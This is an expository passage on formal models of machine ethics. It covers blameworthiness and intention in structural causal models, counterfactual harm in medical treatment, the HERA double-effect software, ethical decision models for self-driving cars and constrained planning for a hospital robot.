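Deleting nodes is a rough way of asking what would have happened otherwise. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, use a more precise tool, the structural causal model. It replaces the probability tables of a Bayesian network with equations. Each variable is a fixed function of its parents and of background factors, and all the uncertainty lies in those factors. In the trolley problem, with A = 1 for throwing the switch, the equations are:

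five die = 1 − A

one dies = A

To answer a counterfactual question, we first use the evidence to update the probabilities of the background factors. We then replace the equation for the action with a new value and solve the remaining equations, keeping the updated probabilities.

A Bayesian network cannot do this, as the care robot's alarm shows. The alarm sounds with probability 0.9 if the patient is in distress and 0.2 if he is well. Suppose he was in distress and it sounded, and we want the probability that it would also have sounded if he had been well. Let the background factor be a number E, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In one possible model, the alarm sounds for a patient in distress when E is below 0.9, and for a well patient when E is below 0.2. The probability we want is then 0.2/0.9, or 22 per cent. In another model, the rule for a patient in distress is the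 same, but the alarm sounds for a well patient when E is above 0.8. It would then sound in both cases only if E is between 0.8 and 0.9, so the probability is 0.1/0.9, or 11 per cent. Both models give the same two probability tables, so we could not tell which is correct from any record of patients and alarms, however long.

### Degrees of blameworthiness

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure how far an agent is to blame for an outcome φ by asking how much less likely another action would have made it. For an action *a* and an alternative *a′*:

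δ = max(0, P(φ | do a) − P(φ | do a′))

Here "do" means that one sets the action from outside, as in the counterfactual calculation. They then reduce the result if the alternative would have cost the agent more:

blameworthiness = δ × [N − max(0, c(a′) − c(a))] / N

The costs of the two actions are c(a) and c(a′), and N is a number larger than any of the costs. The larger N is, the less the costs matter. If there are several alternatives, the one that gives the highest figure is used.

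In one of their cases, six people will die unless the agent pulls a lever. If he pulls it, five of them will still die, but the sixth will die with probability only 0.2. If he does nothing, and pulling the lever would have had no cost, his blameworthiness is 1 − 1 = 0 for the five deaths and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for the sixth. To use invented numbers, if pulling the lever had a cost of 3 and N were 10, his blameworthiness for the sixth death would fall to 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. With a cost of 9, it would be 0.08. Under this definition, a high cost can therefore excuse people for not giving up their own lives to save someone else.

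These figures depend on what one could expect before the action. If the care robot leaves its patient asleep after an alarm, and waking him would have had no drawback, its blameworthiness for neglecting a man in distress is 1/3, whether or not he was in distress. If the alarm did not sound, it is 1/73. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not always use the agent's own probabilities. If a drunk driver sincerely believes that he will get home safely, or a doctor does not know of a drug's dangers because he never read the warnings, they use the probabilities the agent should have had. For a robot, someone would have to decide what a careful designer would have known.

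The definition reduces an agent's blameworthiness if somebody else would have caused the same harm anyway. In an example based on one by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Jones poisons Smith. If he had not, a man called Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith instead. If Black was certain to succeed, Smith would have died whatever Jones did at first, so Jones's blameworthiness is zero. If Black had a 70 per cent chance of succeeding, Jones's blameworthiness is 0.3. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable, and add that such certainty is unrealistic. Many people would still think that a successful poisoner deserves more than 0.3. The best defence is that moral responsibility depends on causation and intention as well as blameworthiness, and Jones both caused the death and intended it. He counts as a cause because their definition of causation lets one hold fixed the fact that Black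 did not intervene.

The same difficulty affects groups. If each fisherman in a fleet justifiably expects the others to overfish, each is only slightly to blame for the collapse of the stock, because his own restraint would have changed little. But the fleet, viewed as a single agent, has a blameworthiness close to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the low individual figures disconcerting and leave open how to divide the group's blame among its members.

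Blameworthiness also doesn't depend on the agent's purpose. In the original trolley problem, if acting requires no sacrifice, a bystander scores 1 for the man's death by throwing the switch, or 1 for the deaths of the five by leaving it alone. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore define intention separately, much as in the 2015 model. Roughly, an agent intends to affect a set of variables if some other action would have been at least as good if those variables already had the values the agent wanted.

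The definition needs sets because an agent may have two sufficient motives. Suppose Louis plants a bomb to kill both Rufus and Sibella, and either death would be reason enough. He would still plant it if just one of them were certain to die anyway, so testing the deaths one at a time would wrongly show that he intended neither.

The answers depend on which variables the model includes and which alternative actions are compared. In the loop case, the bystander intends only the collision if the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, but intends the death if a single variable covers both. In another example, an agent rescues George instead of two other people because rescuing the two would ruin the agent's new shoes. Compared with doing nothing, the agent intends only to save George. The agent counts as intending to spare the shoes only if the comparison includes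 rescuing the two. A designer could therefore make a machine's intentions look better by leaving out the option it should have taken.

### Equal outcomes, unequal harm

Doctors are supposed to avoid doing harm, which is different from securing the best average result. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) illustrate this in *Counterfactual harm* with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent through an allergic reaction. The survival rate for treatment 1 is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, the same as for treatment 2. If utility is 1 for survival and 0 for death, the two have equal expected utility.

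The difference appears when we consider what would have happened to the same patients without treatment. The table is based on the assumption that the allergy is as common among patients who would have recovered anyway as among those who would not.

| Of 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Live, and would have lived untreated | 50 | 40 |
| Live, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
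| Die, and would have died untreated | 20 | 10 |
| Die, but would have lived untreated | 0 | 10 |

Treatment 2 kills ten people who would have lived, and treatment 1 kills nobody. Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action *a*, in circumstances *x* with outcome *y*, by comparison with a default action *ā*, which here is no treatment:

h(a, x, y) = Σ_y\* P(Y_ā = y\* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)}

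Each *y\** is an outcome that the default might have produced, and its probability is conditioned on what actually happened. The harm is the average amount by which the person would have been better off under the default, counted as zero if they would not have been. Benefit is the same with the two utilities swapped. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1 and an expected benefit of 0.4, while treatment 1 has 0 and 0.3. In both cases, benefit minus harm is 0.3, which is also the gain in expected utility over no treatment. Richens and colleagues prove that this equality always holds. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm for an equal amount of extra benefit.

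To make the agent averse to harm, they subtract a penalty:

V = U − λh

With any λ above zero, the agent chooses treatment 1, because treatment 2 now scores 0.8 − 0.1λ. But harm aversion can lead to more deaths. Suppose that only 10 per cent of patients are allergic to treatment 2. It then saves 90 in 100 and kills five who would have lived, for a score of 0.9 − 0.05λ. An agent with λ above 2 would still choose treatment 1, and ten more patients in every hundred would die. Ethicists have long disagreed about whether that is admirable restraint or a serious mistake, and choosing a value for λ takes a position without settling the dispute.

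The harm penalty differs from risk aversion. In another example, an artificial assistant manages Alice's investment of $80, which has an expected return of $100 with a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can multiply her stake by up to 20, cancel the investment and return the $80, or make a trade that adds a certain $10 to whatever she would have earned. An agent that penalises variance never makes the trade, however risk-averse it is, because the trade doesn't reduce the variance of her return. An agent with a harm penalty makes the trade once λ exceeds about 12, because the trade can never leave Alice worse off. With a lower λ, this agent multiplies her stake by 20.

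Richens and colleagues also applied the penalty to a published model of how patients respond to different doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. With λ at 100, the best dose falls from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day. Near the best dose, accepting a 2 per cent smaller effect on symptoms reduces the expected harm by 90 per cent. Researchers cannot observe the same patient both with and without the drug at the same time, so the size of the harm depends on the model's assumptions about how each patient would otherwise have fared.

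### Why adjusting the utilities is not enough

Richens and colleagues prove that the simpler method of adjusting utilities, such as giving deaths after treatment 2 a lower utility, cannot reliably produce the same caution. Their theorem covers all "factual objectives", which are expected values of some function J(a, x, y) of the action, the circumstances and the outcome. Expected utility is one of them. They call an action strictly harmful if another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm.

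According to the theorem, for any factual objective there is some change in the way actions lead to outcomes after which at least one policy that maximises the objective is strictly harmful. This holds even if the agent retrains after the change. The theorem assumes that:

- a single agent takes a single action;
- no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome;
- there are at least two actions besides the default, and for any two of these three actions, the best outcome of one is better for the person than the worst outcome of the other.

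The last condition rules out, for example, a patient who would rather die with treatment than live without it.

The two treatments show why the adjustment fails. Suppose the designer scores a death after treatment 2 at −1 and any other death at 0. Treatment 1 then scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the agent correctly chooses treatment 1. Now suppose the two drugs swap mechanisms, so that treatment 1 kills allergic patients and treatment 2 at worst does nothing. The agent still chooses treatment 1. Retraining doesn't help, because each treatment still saves 80 patients in 100 and the data are unchanged.

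By contrast, maximising V is never strictly harmful in any environment for any λ above zero. But the agent can calculate V only if it knows the structural causal model, including the new one after a change. If a trial finds that 80 in 100 patients survive with treatment and 50 in 100 without, the treatment could have caused anywhere from 0 to 20 deaths. Richens and colleagues note that an agent without the full model can use an upper bound on the harm. Here the bound is 20 for both treatments, so it would not distinguish between them. The agent would need other evidence, such as which patients died of an allergic reaction. The theorem also gives no estimate of how often dangerous changes occur.

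### What to compare with

Pre-emption is a standard objection to counterfactual accounts of harm. Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs, but if she had not, Eve would have robbed him a moment later. Bob is no worse off than he would have been, so Alice seems not to have harmed him. Richens and colleagues reply that one can measure harm along chosen causal paths. Eve did not actually rob Bob, and if that is held fixed, he would have kept his clubs if Alice had left him alone, so she directly harmed him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner hold Black's inaction fixed in the same way to show that Jones caused Smith's death.

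The reply works for the robbery, but someone has to choose which paths count. Suppose Alice steals $1 from Bob and happens to prevent Eve from stealing $2. In another case, Alice shoots Bob dead because Eve is about to torture him to death and Alice cannot stop her any other way. The same equations describe both cases. Most people would say that the thief harmed Bob, but Richens and colleagues accept the intuition that the shooter did not. They get these answers by ignoring Alice's effect on Eve in the first case and including it in the second. They treat the cases differently because Alice shoots in order to prevent the torture, so measuring harm here depends on a prior judgement about intention.

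Someone also has to choose the default. Alice does not harm Bob by failing to give him golf clubs as a present, but she does harm him by failing to hand them over if she is a shop assistant and he has already paid for them. For the second case, Richens and colleagues change the default from keeping the clubs to handing them over, so that it reflects what Alice owes Bob.

The choice of default can reverse a medical decision. Treatment 2 is the harmful one when the default is no treatment, but a hospital where treatment 2 is standard practice might use that as the default instead. Treatment 2 then has zero harm by definition, while treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, because 16 patients in 100 would die on treatment 1 but live on treatment 2. An agent averse to harm would now choose treatment 2. Richens and colleagues consider the freedom to set the default an advantage, and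 would use no treatment as the default when asking whether a drug is intrinsically harmful. That default is sensible for drugs, but a machine that makes many kinds of decisions would need a default for each.

### Double effect in the HERA software

The doctrine of double effect uses intention and causation directly to decide what is permissible. It allows an action with a bad effect if the agent intends only the good effects, the bad one is not a means to them, and the good is great enough. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, put the doctrine into a software library called HERA, short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents", which can also judge the same situation by other principles, such as utilitarianism. The designer describes the situation in a structural causal model whose variables are all true or false, and adds the utilities and a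 list of what the agent intends by each action. An action passes the test of double effect if:

- the action itself is good or neutral;
- the agent intends nothing bad;
- the agent intends something good;
- no bad consequence causes a good one;
- the direct consequences have a positive total utility.

In one example, a robot falsely tells the elderly Mr Smith that it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises. His false belief (utility −1) motivates him to exercise, which makes him healthy (utility 5). The utilitarian principle permits the lie, but the principle of double effect forbids it because the false belief is what brings about the good result. The robot can report which condition the action violates, and *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments* extends the software to compute which facts are sufficient or necessary for a judgement.

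A second example is less convincing. A boat is about to sink with four people aboard, and the crew can save three of them by throwing the biggest into the sea. HERA permits this under double effect. Lindner and colleagues explain that throwing him overboard is not a cause of his death, because he would have drowned anyway. This is the problem of pre-emption again, and under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition the crew would be a cause of his death. HERA would still permit the action under that definition. In its equations, the boat stays afloat because the man is no longer in it, so his death is not a means to anything. In the loop case, separating the collision from the death likewise prevents the death from counting as a means.

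HERA handles uncertainty by keeping several causal models, each with a probability. Lindner and colleagues demonstrate this with the Cake or Death example. Four models cover the combinations of cakes being good or bad and deaths being good or bad, and each starts with a probability of 0.25. The robot then observes people praising or condemning things. Praise has a probability of 0.8 if its object is good and 0.2 if it is bad, and condemnation has the reverse probabilities. After the robot sees someone praise a cake and someone condemn a death, the model in which only cakes are good has a probability of 0.64.

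To judge an action, HERA adds up the probabilities of the models in which a principle permits it. Under the utilitarian principle, baking is now permissible with probability 0.8 and killing with probability 0.2. These figures do not reflect how bad a mistake would be. An action that scores 0.8 could have a 0.2 probability of being a small wrong or of being a massacre, and expected utility would distinguish the two cases. Lindner and colleagues use the figures to track the robot's moral beliefs and do not propose a rule for acting on them.

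The uncertainty also covers only the values of the consequences. Within each model, an action either causes a death or does not. The 2017 version of HERA therefore cannot apply double effect to a doctor's decision about treatment 2, where the drug has a one in five chance of killing the patient. Lindner and colleagues leave uncertainty about causes and intentions to future work.

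## Self-driving cars: hidden pedestrians and unavoidable collisions

A lorry parked beside a pedestrian crossing may hide someone who is about to walk out. Slowing down protects a person who may not be there, but delays the people in the car. If somebody does step out and the driver can no longer stop, the driver has to choose whom to hit. Engineers have built Markov models for both situations.

In *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, Thornton, Lewis and colleagues (2018) designed a controller for a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Value sensitive design connects human values to engineering specifications and repeats the design over several rounds. They argue that human drivers balance safety, legality and mobility, and that the public will probably judge self-driving cars by similar values. The controller is a POMDP that sets the car's acceleration according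 to the probability it assigns to a pedestrian crossing.

### A pedestrian the car cannot see

*Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (Thornton, 2018) describes a closely related model. The state consists of the car's speed, its distance along a 60-metre path, and whether a pedestrian is crossing. Only the last of these is hidden from the car. At each time step, the car chooses a speed between 0 and 100 per cent of its desired speed, in increments of ten percentage points.

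The car makes two kinds of observation. A lidar, which measures distances with lasers, maps the surroundings onto a grid of small tiles, and the car counts the tiles it cannot see. A separate detector reports whether there is a pedestrian. Thornton does not match the rewards to the three values, but the match is fairly clear:

| Event | Reward | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The car reaches the end of its path | +100 | Mobility |
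| It keeps moving while a pedestrian is crossing | −50 | Safety and legality |
| It exceeds 6 m/s when it cannot see a pedestrian crossing | −5 | Safety |

These numbers determine how the model trades one value against another. If the car incurred the −50 penalty only once, it would still earn a net 50 by driving past a pedestrian and finishing. The model protects pedestrians because the penalty applies at every step on which the car keeps moving. Halving the length of a step, perhaps for smoother control, would therefore roughly double the weight of the pedestrian's right of way. The penalty is also the same at 1 m/s as at 10 m/s, although the faster car would injure the pedestrian more severely.

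Thornton compared the POMDP in simulation with two other controllers. A baseline drove more slowly the more tiles were hidden, and an "oracle" was always given the pedestrian's position. When the pedestrian was behind the parked vehicle, the oracle yielded. The baseline slowed down, sped up again and narrowly missed the pedestrian. The POMDP car slowed to about 2 m/s and got stuck behind the parked vehicle, because its steering controller plans a shorter distance ahead at lower speeds and could no longer find a way round. When the pedestrian was in plain view, all three cars stopped at the crossing, although the POMDP car had barely got past the parked vehicle on the way.

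When the pedestrian was hidden, the baseline failed on safety and legality, and the POMDP failed on mobility. Thornton calls the POMDP car too conservative and says its observation model most needs improving. In that model, every observation is equally likely when nobody is crossing, which, taken literally, means the detector gives a false alarm half the time. When somebody is crossing, detection is 30 per cent more likely. If that means 80 per cent instead of 50, a car that starts at even odds and detects nobody still calculates a probability of 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or 0.29, that somebody is crossing. A better model would also give less weight to detecting nobody when more of the crossing is hidden.

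The solution method may add to the car's caution. Thornton used QMDP, an approximation that assumes the car will know the true state after its next step. With a probability of 0.29, moving now has an expected penalty of about 14, while waiting seems to mean only a moment's delay before the car knows the true state. If the view doesn't improve, the car repeats the same calculation at the next step. QMDP also gives no value to actions that gather information. Thornton considers this harmless because the car's actions don't gather information, but the car's position determines what its lidar can see, just as a human driver can edge forward to see past a parked lorry.

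Thornton and colleagues also tested their controller in real time on an experimental vehicle on a closed course. Thornton's doctoral dissertation, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (2018), reports two rounds of design with closed-course tests. Value sensitive design calls for further rounds when a car turns out to serve one value at the expense of another.

### When every action ends in a collision

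In *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles* (2020), de Moura, Chatila and colleagues assume that the car can see everyone, so they use an MDP. The state is the car's own position, direction, speed and steering angle. Each action combines one of three accelerations with one of five steering rates. It usually has a 0.8 probability of succeeding, a 0.1 probability of steering the car slightly too far left and a 0.1 probability of steering it slightly too far right. The reward falls if the car strays from its route, runs late, breaks a traffic rule or gets too close to another road user. The penalty for getting too close is about ten times the penalty for breaking a rule, so the car will not risk a collision to obey a rule.

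This reward does not measure how badly anyone would be hurt. When every available action leads to a collision, the car stops using it and compares harms instead. The harm to a road user is

h = c × |v_after − v_before|

where *c* stands for physical vulnerability and the other factor is the change in velocity in the crash. For two vehicles, the velocity afterwards comes from conservation of momentum, as if they stuck together. In the simulation the self-driving car weighs 2,185 kg with its passenger and the other car weighs 1,145 kg. If they met head-on at 5 m/s each, both would end up moving at 1.6 m/s in the heavier car's direction. The heavier car's velocity would change by 3.4 m/s and the lighter car's by 6.6, so the people in the lighter car would suffer about twice the harm. A pedestrian takes on the velocity of the car, whose own passengers suffer no harm at all. The expected harm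 of an action averages these figures over the ways the steering might turn out.

De Moura and colleagues then apply one of three moral rules:

- The utilitarian rule minimises the total expected harm.
- The contractarian rule, based on John Rawls's theory of justice, starts from the action that spreads expected harm most evenly. It then reduces the largest individual harm, provided that nobody else's increases.
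- The egalitarian rule also adds up the harms, but weights them by their variance to discourage large differences.

In the test, two pedestrians walk into the road and the car swerves into the opposite lane, where it meets an oncoming car. All three rules steer equally hard in the same direction, and the car hits the first pedestrian each time. The choices differ in speed:

| Rule | Choice | Expected harm: own car, first pedestrian, other car, second pedestrian | Speed when it hits the pedestrian |
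|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Slow down | 0.36, 3.90, 0.69, 0 | 3.1 m/s |
| Contractarian | Keep speed | 0.38, 4.38, 0.73, 4.00 | 4.0 m/s |
| Egalitarian | Accelerate | 0.43, 4.91, 0.82, 4.60 | 4.5 m/s |

The published figures do not support the conclusion that the utilitarian car is gentler than the contractarian one. De Moura and colleagues say that the car was in the same state under every rule, yet the harms they list for slowing down and steering hard add up to 5.0 in the utilitarian test, 10.6 in the contractarian and 14.3 in the egalitarian. Under either the utilitarian or the contractarian rule, the car keeps its speed when given the figures from the contractarian test and slows down when given those from the utilitarian test. The two cars therefore chose differently because the estimates of harm differed, not because the moral theories disagreed.

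The egalitarian choice, accelerating, is stranger. In the same test, keeping speed would have given expected harms of 0.39, 4.69, 0.74 and 0, which is better for everyone. Measured by standard deviation, the harms from accelerating are also less equal, so a fairer distribution can't justify the greater total harm. Unless one of the figures is a misprint, something is wrong with the rule's scoring. De Moura and colleagues find that the egalitarian rule had the worst consequences of the three rules and suggest trying another formula.

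The utilitarian rule has a different flaw. It counts each vehicle as one road user, however many people are inside, so a full minibus counts the same as a car with only a driver. No utilitarian would accept this.

### Ethical valences

*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020), a companion paper, gives a clearer example of how the moral rule can change the decision. It starts from the idea that everyone on the road has a claim on the car not to be harmed, and that the claim is stronger the worse the injury would be. Each person also has an ethical valence, a rank for how socially acceptable it is to satisfy that person's claim. In the paper's illustration, young pedestrians rank highest, followed by old pedestrians, young passengers, old passengers, adult pedestrians and adult passengers. The paper bases this order on surveys such as the Moral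 Machine.

A "moral profile" then determines how the car weighs its passengers against everyone else. Under risk-averse altruism, it protects the person with the highest valence unless this puts its passengers at severe risk. Under threshold egoism, it protects its passengers unless this puts someone with a higher valence at severe risk. Severity depends on the change in velocity. The limits are 6.94 m/s for hitting a pedestrian and 7.78 m/s for a frontal crash, which usually correspond to a 10 per cent chance of serious injury.

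Evans and colleagues apply both profiles to a car with a child and two adults inside. It can hit another car, a young pedestrian or a wall:

| Profile | Car travelling at 15 m/s | Car travelling at 7.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse altruism | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| Threshold egoism | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

At 15 m/s every collision is severe. The altruistic car can spare the pedestrian, a child, only by putting its passengers at severe risk, so it hits the child. This minimises the passengers' expected harm, which is 2.46 if the car hits the child and 12.64 if it hits the wall. The egoistic car is not allowed to put the child at severe risk, so it hits the wall. The names "altruistic" and "egoistic" are therefore misleading when lives are most at stake. At the lower speed, hitting either the child or the wall is below the limit for severe risk, so each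 car follows its main preference.

The limits also make the choice abrupt. An altruistic car hits the wall if the impact speed would be 7.7 m/s, but hits the child if it would be 7.8 m/s, so a tiny error in measuring speed can determine who is injured. Any rule has a point where the decision changes, but when maximising expected utility, the two options are almost equally good at that point, so a small error loses little expected utility.

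The measure of harm is rough too. Evans and colleagues set the vulnerability factor at 1 / (1 − p), where *p* is the probability of serious injury. Their published harms at the higher speed imply a factor of about 1.11 for both the pedestrian and the passengers, as if *p* were 10 per cent for each. The harm is therefore 15.7 for a child hit at 51 km/h and 15.8 for passengers whose car hits a wall at that speed. This does not affect the choices in the table, but it would greatly affect the results of a rule that added up harms.

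The valences are the most controversial part. A German ethics commission on automated driving rejected any distinction by age or gender, but the illustrative ranking depends on age. Evans and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest that a ranking by type of road user, such as cyclist or pedestrian, might be acceptable. Even a criterion that seems harmless can have bad effects. In an example they take from Noah Goodall, a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists does less harm by hitting the one with a helmet, but this gives motorcyclists a reason not to wear helmets.

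Evans and colleagues offer a framework in which others can supply the ranking or profile, and do not say which one is right. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) extends the framework to several decision rules. This flexibility is useful for comparing policies.

### Small risks and forced choices

Adding up harms and delays across people is easier to defend at the crossing than in a forced collision. Suppose, with invented figures, that slowing from 10 to 6 m/s over the last 30 metres takes two extra seconds and reduces the chance of hitting someone from 1 to 0.2 in a million. Over a million approaches, the delays total 23 days and the cars hit 0.8 fewer people on average. Each delay is trivial, nobody knows in advance who would be hit, and most people are pedestrians on some days and passengers on others. Nearly everyone can therefore expect to benefit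 if cars slow down.

In a forced collision, the car can already identify the people at risk, and one of them will suffer most of the harm so that another does not, getting nothing in return. Minimising total harm still matters, but people can reasonably ask whether passengers should bear more of the danger because they chose to travel by car, or whether a car should give its own passengers special protection. An expected-cost rule accounts for these considerations only if the designer has built them into the costs.

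Ordinary driving also raises the question of who bears the harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car is passing between a cyclist and oncoming traffic. If it keeps close to the cyclist, it injures the cyclist on 4 passes in a million and its passengers on none. If it moves out, it injures the cyclist on 2 and its passengers on 3. A car that minimises total risk keeps close to the cyclist, since 4 is less than 2 + 3. A car that minimises the greatest individual risk moves out, since 3 is less than 4. No single pass is a dilemma, but over millions of passes the choice between these rules determines whether cyclists or passengers are injured more often.

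Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, argues that the trolley problem has distracted experts from design choices that matter far more morally, and that these choices are visible only in the mathematics the cars use, including POMDPs and value functions. The work of de Moura and colleagues unintentionally supports her. They created their dilemma by moving the oncoming car abruptly into place within a single time step. In their tests of ordinary driving, the self-driving car looked only two seconds ahead and began to swerve round the pedestrians without knowing how the manoeuvre would end. When the oncoming car started 80 metres away, the self-driving car reached a point where it could no longer avoid a crash, and it hit a wall. Looking one step further ahead prevented this, so better routine planning removed the dilemma without any need for a moral rule.

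De Moura and colleagues reply that dilemmas, however rare, will still happen because sensors and actions are uncertain and city traffic is complicated. If designers ignore them, the car will resolve them using criteria meant for ordinary driving, and the results may be morally unjustifiable. Evans and colleagues add that self-driving cars would prevent only 90 per cent of accidents even under the most optimistic forecasts, and that about 1.35 million people die on the roads each year.

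The forecast shows that crashes will continue. But a crash is a dilemma only if the car has time to recognise its options and enough control to choose between them, and nobody has shown that this is common. The point about default criteria is stronger, because a car in a forced collision will do something, and its designer has influenced what it does even without thinking about it. Designers therefore need some policy for forced collisions. But the many small choices about speed and distance deserve most of the attention, because they affect far more people and also determine how often a car has no safe option.

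*Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) treats a crossing with limited visibility as a typical ethical problem, in which slowing down protects pedestrians but holds up traffic. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) considers a car stuck behind a slow cyclist on a road where double yellow lines forbid overtaking. After a few seconds, the human driver takes control and overtakes. The framework scores the paths the car could take, using mathematical functions that represent the priorities of policymakers, vulnerable road users and passengers. A car could use these scores to identify cases where breaking a rule may serve everyone's reasons better than obeying it.

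AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) describes a proposal that starts earlier, during design. Engineers already specify the road types, weather and speeds in which a car can operate safely. The proposal adds ethical and social conditions to these limits, so that designers anticipate conflicts between values before the car encounters them. Showing that either approach makes cars treat people better would require trials in public traffic, a harder test than the closed course where Thornton and colleagues drove their car or the simulator de Moura and colleagues used.

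## Ethics as a constraint on the plan or as a weighted reward

De Moura and colleagues' car applied a separate moral rule only when a crash was unavoidable, and otherwise followed an ordinary reward. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) proposes that moral principles should limit a machine's choices all the time. Its example is a hospital robot that looks after up to three patients in separate rooms. Travelling drains the robot's battery, and once it starts recharging, it cannot stop until the battery is full. Patients may call it for anything from a drink of water to resuscitation.

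The robot maximises expected utility. It receives rewards for completing tasks and a penalty for running out of power, and the reward for saving a life is larger than that penalty. Suppose it is with a patient who needs resuscitation. It has enough power to resuscitate him but not to reach the charging station afterwards, and it expects other patients to need resuscitation later. If charging then has the higher expected utility, the robot goes to charge and leaves him to die.

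### Why changing the utilities does not help

Raising the reward for saving a life may not make the robot resuscitate a patient instead of charging its battery. Suppose, with invented figures, that a life saved is worth V, a flat battery carries a penalty of 10, and a fully charged robot would save 1.5 lives later on average. Resuscitating now is worth V − 10 and charging is worth 1.5V. Charging scores higher however large V is, because raising V also raises the value of the lives saved later.

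The designer could instead add a penalty for walking away from a dying patient. To make the robot stay, the penalty would have to be more than 0.5V + 10 here, or more than 2V + 10 if the robot expected to save three lives later. Whatever penalty the designer chooses, the robot will leave if it expects to save enough people later.

Baum and colleagues think that at least some ethicists would want the robot to stay. They argue that even those who disagree should not build a robot that leaves, because people who saw it turn round and go would stop trusting it. This argument is about consequences, so a utilitarian could include the loss of trust in the utilities. Baum and colleagues accept that this might be enough for a full moral agent, which would take such effects into account. But their robot is not one, and they doubt that common-sense morality is consequentialist. They want explicit rules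 that guarantee in advance what the robot will not do. Under such rules, the robot in the invented case would save one life instead of an average of 1.5.

### Filtering the options first

Baum and colleagues' basic design has two steps. A "deontic filter" (deontic means "concerning duty") removes the options that moral principles rule out, and the robot then maximises expected utility among the rest. The principles are ranked, and the highest one that applies decides. For the hospital robot, they suggest this filter:

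- If the task is urgent, the robot must answer the call.
- If the task is trivial and the robot could not get back to the charging station afterwards, it must charge.
- Otherwise, it may do either.

With this filter, the robot resuscitates the patient no matter how many others it expects to save later. But it has to know what the patient needs, and it does not know this when a call comes in. Calls carry no priority, because patients might mark every call as urgent, so the robot has only probabilities for what each patient needs.

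Baum and colleagues therefore have the robot go through all the possible cases. Each principle that applies in a case gives the robot a reason to act, whose strength depends on the probability of the case and the importance of the principle. Suppose that strength is the product of the two, and that the robot's battery is too low for it to answer a call and return. The caller needs resuscitation with probability 0.02 and otherwise wants something trivial. If the first principle has an importance of 20 and the second an importance of 1, the reason to answer has a strength of 0.4 and the reason to charge 0.98. The robot charges, and would answer only if the first principle's importance were above 49.

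The designer is again choosing numbers that determine when to risk a life. Baum and colleagues mention that a principle could have infinite weight, which would restore the guarantee, but the robot would then have to answer every call with even a one-in-a-million chance of being urgent, until its battery ran out.

### Choosing among permissible plans

A filter that checks one decision at a time can also let a machine take a series of permissible steps into a situation where it has no permissible option left. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, avoid this by applying moral requirements to whole policies. Their system has three parts:

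- a task model, here an MDP, which describes the job and has no moral content;
- an ethical context, which contains the information needed to judge the machine's conduct;
- a moral principle ρ, which classifies every policy as moral or immoral.

The machine searches for the policy π with the highest task value V^π among those that satisfy ρ. Svegliato and colleagues keep ethics out of the reward for two reasons. Small changes to a reward function can have large and unpredictable effects on behaviour. A single reward also forces the designer to convert moral considerations into the units of the task, such as minutes of driving.

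They find the best permissible policy with a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are weighted sums. The unknowns are the quantities μ(s, a), the discounted number of times that the agent can expect to take action *a* in state *s*. Without ethics, the problem is to maximise

Σₛ,ₐ μ(s, a) × R(s, a)

where no μ is negative and, for every state *s′*,

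Σₐ μ(s′, a) = d(s′) + γ × Σₛ,ₐ T(s, a, s′) × μ(s, a)

Here d(s′) is the probability of starting in *s′*. The equation ensures that the agent acts in a state only as often as it starts or arrives there. The solution gives the policy directly, because in each state the agent takes each action in proportion to its μ. A moral principle adds further constraints on μ.

Svegliato and colleagues offer three principles, which they describe as simplified versions of well-known theories:

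- **Divine command theory** judges an action by whether a divine being commands or forbids it. The designer lists forbidden states, and μ must be zero for any action that could lead to one.
- **Prima facie duties** are basic duties that can conflict, as in the theory of the philosopher W. D. Ross. Neglecting a duty incurs a penalty, and the expected total penalty must not exceed a tolerance τ.
- **Virtue ethics** judges an action by whether a virtuous person would do it. The designer supplies examples of a moral exemplar's behaviour, and the agent may take an action in a state only if the exemplar did so there.

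The first principle rules out any chance of reaching a forbidden state, so it is unusable for many serious harms. If the hospital robot had to avoid any state in which a dying patient was alone, no policy would be permissible, because two patients might need resuscitation at once. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system unrealizable and advise its developer to reconsider it.

The principle of prima facie duties is much closer to expected utility, because it adds up penalties and averages them over possible outcomes. Suppose a car can drive along a road in two minutes by neglecting a duty, with a penalty of 10, or in three minutes without neglecting any. If the tolerance is 4, the best policy is to choose at random, driving fast with probability 0.4. The average time is then 2.6 minutes, and the expected penalty is 4, the most that the tolerance allows.

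The virtue principle depends on how many situations the examples cover. The agent has no permitted action in a state that no exemplar visited, so it must avoid such states.

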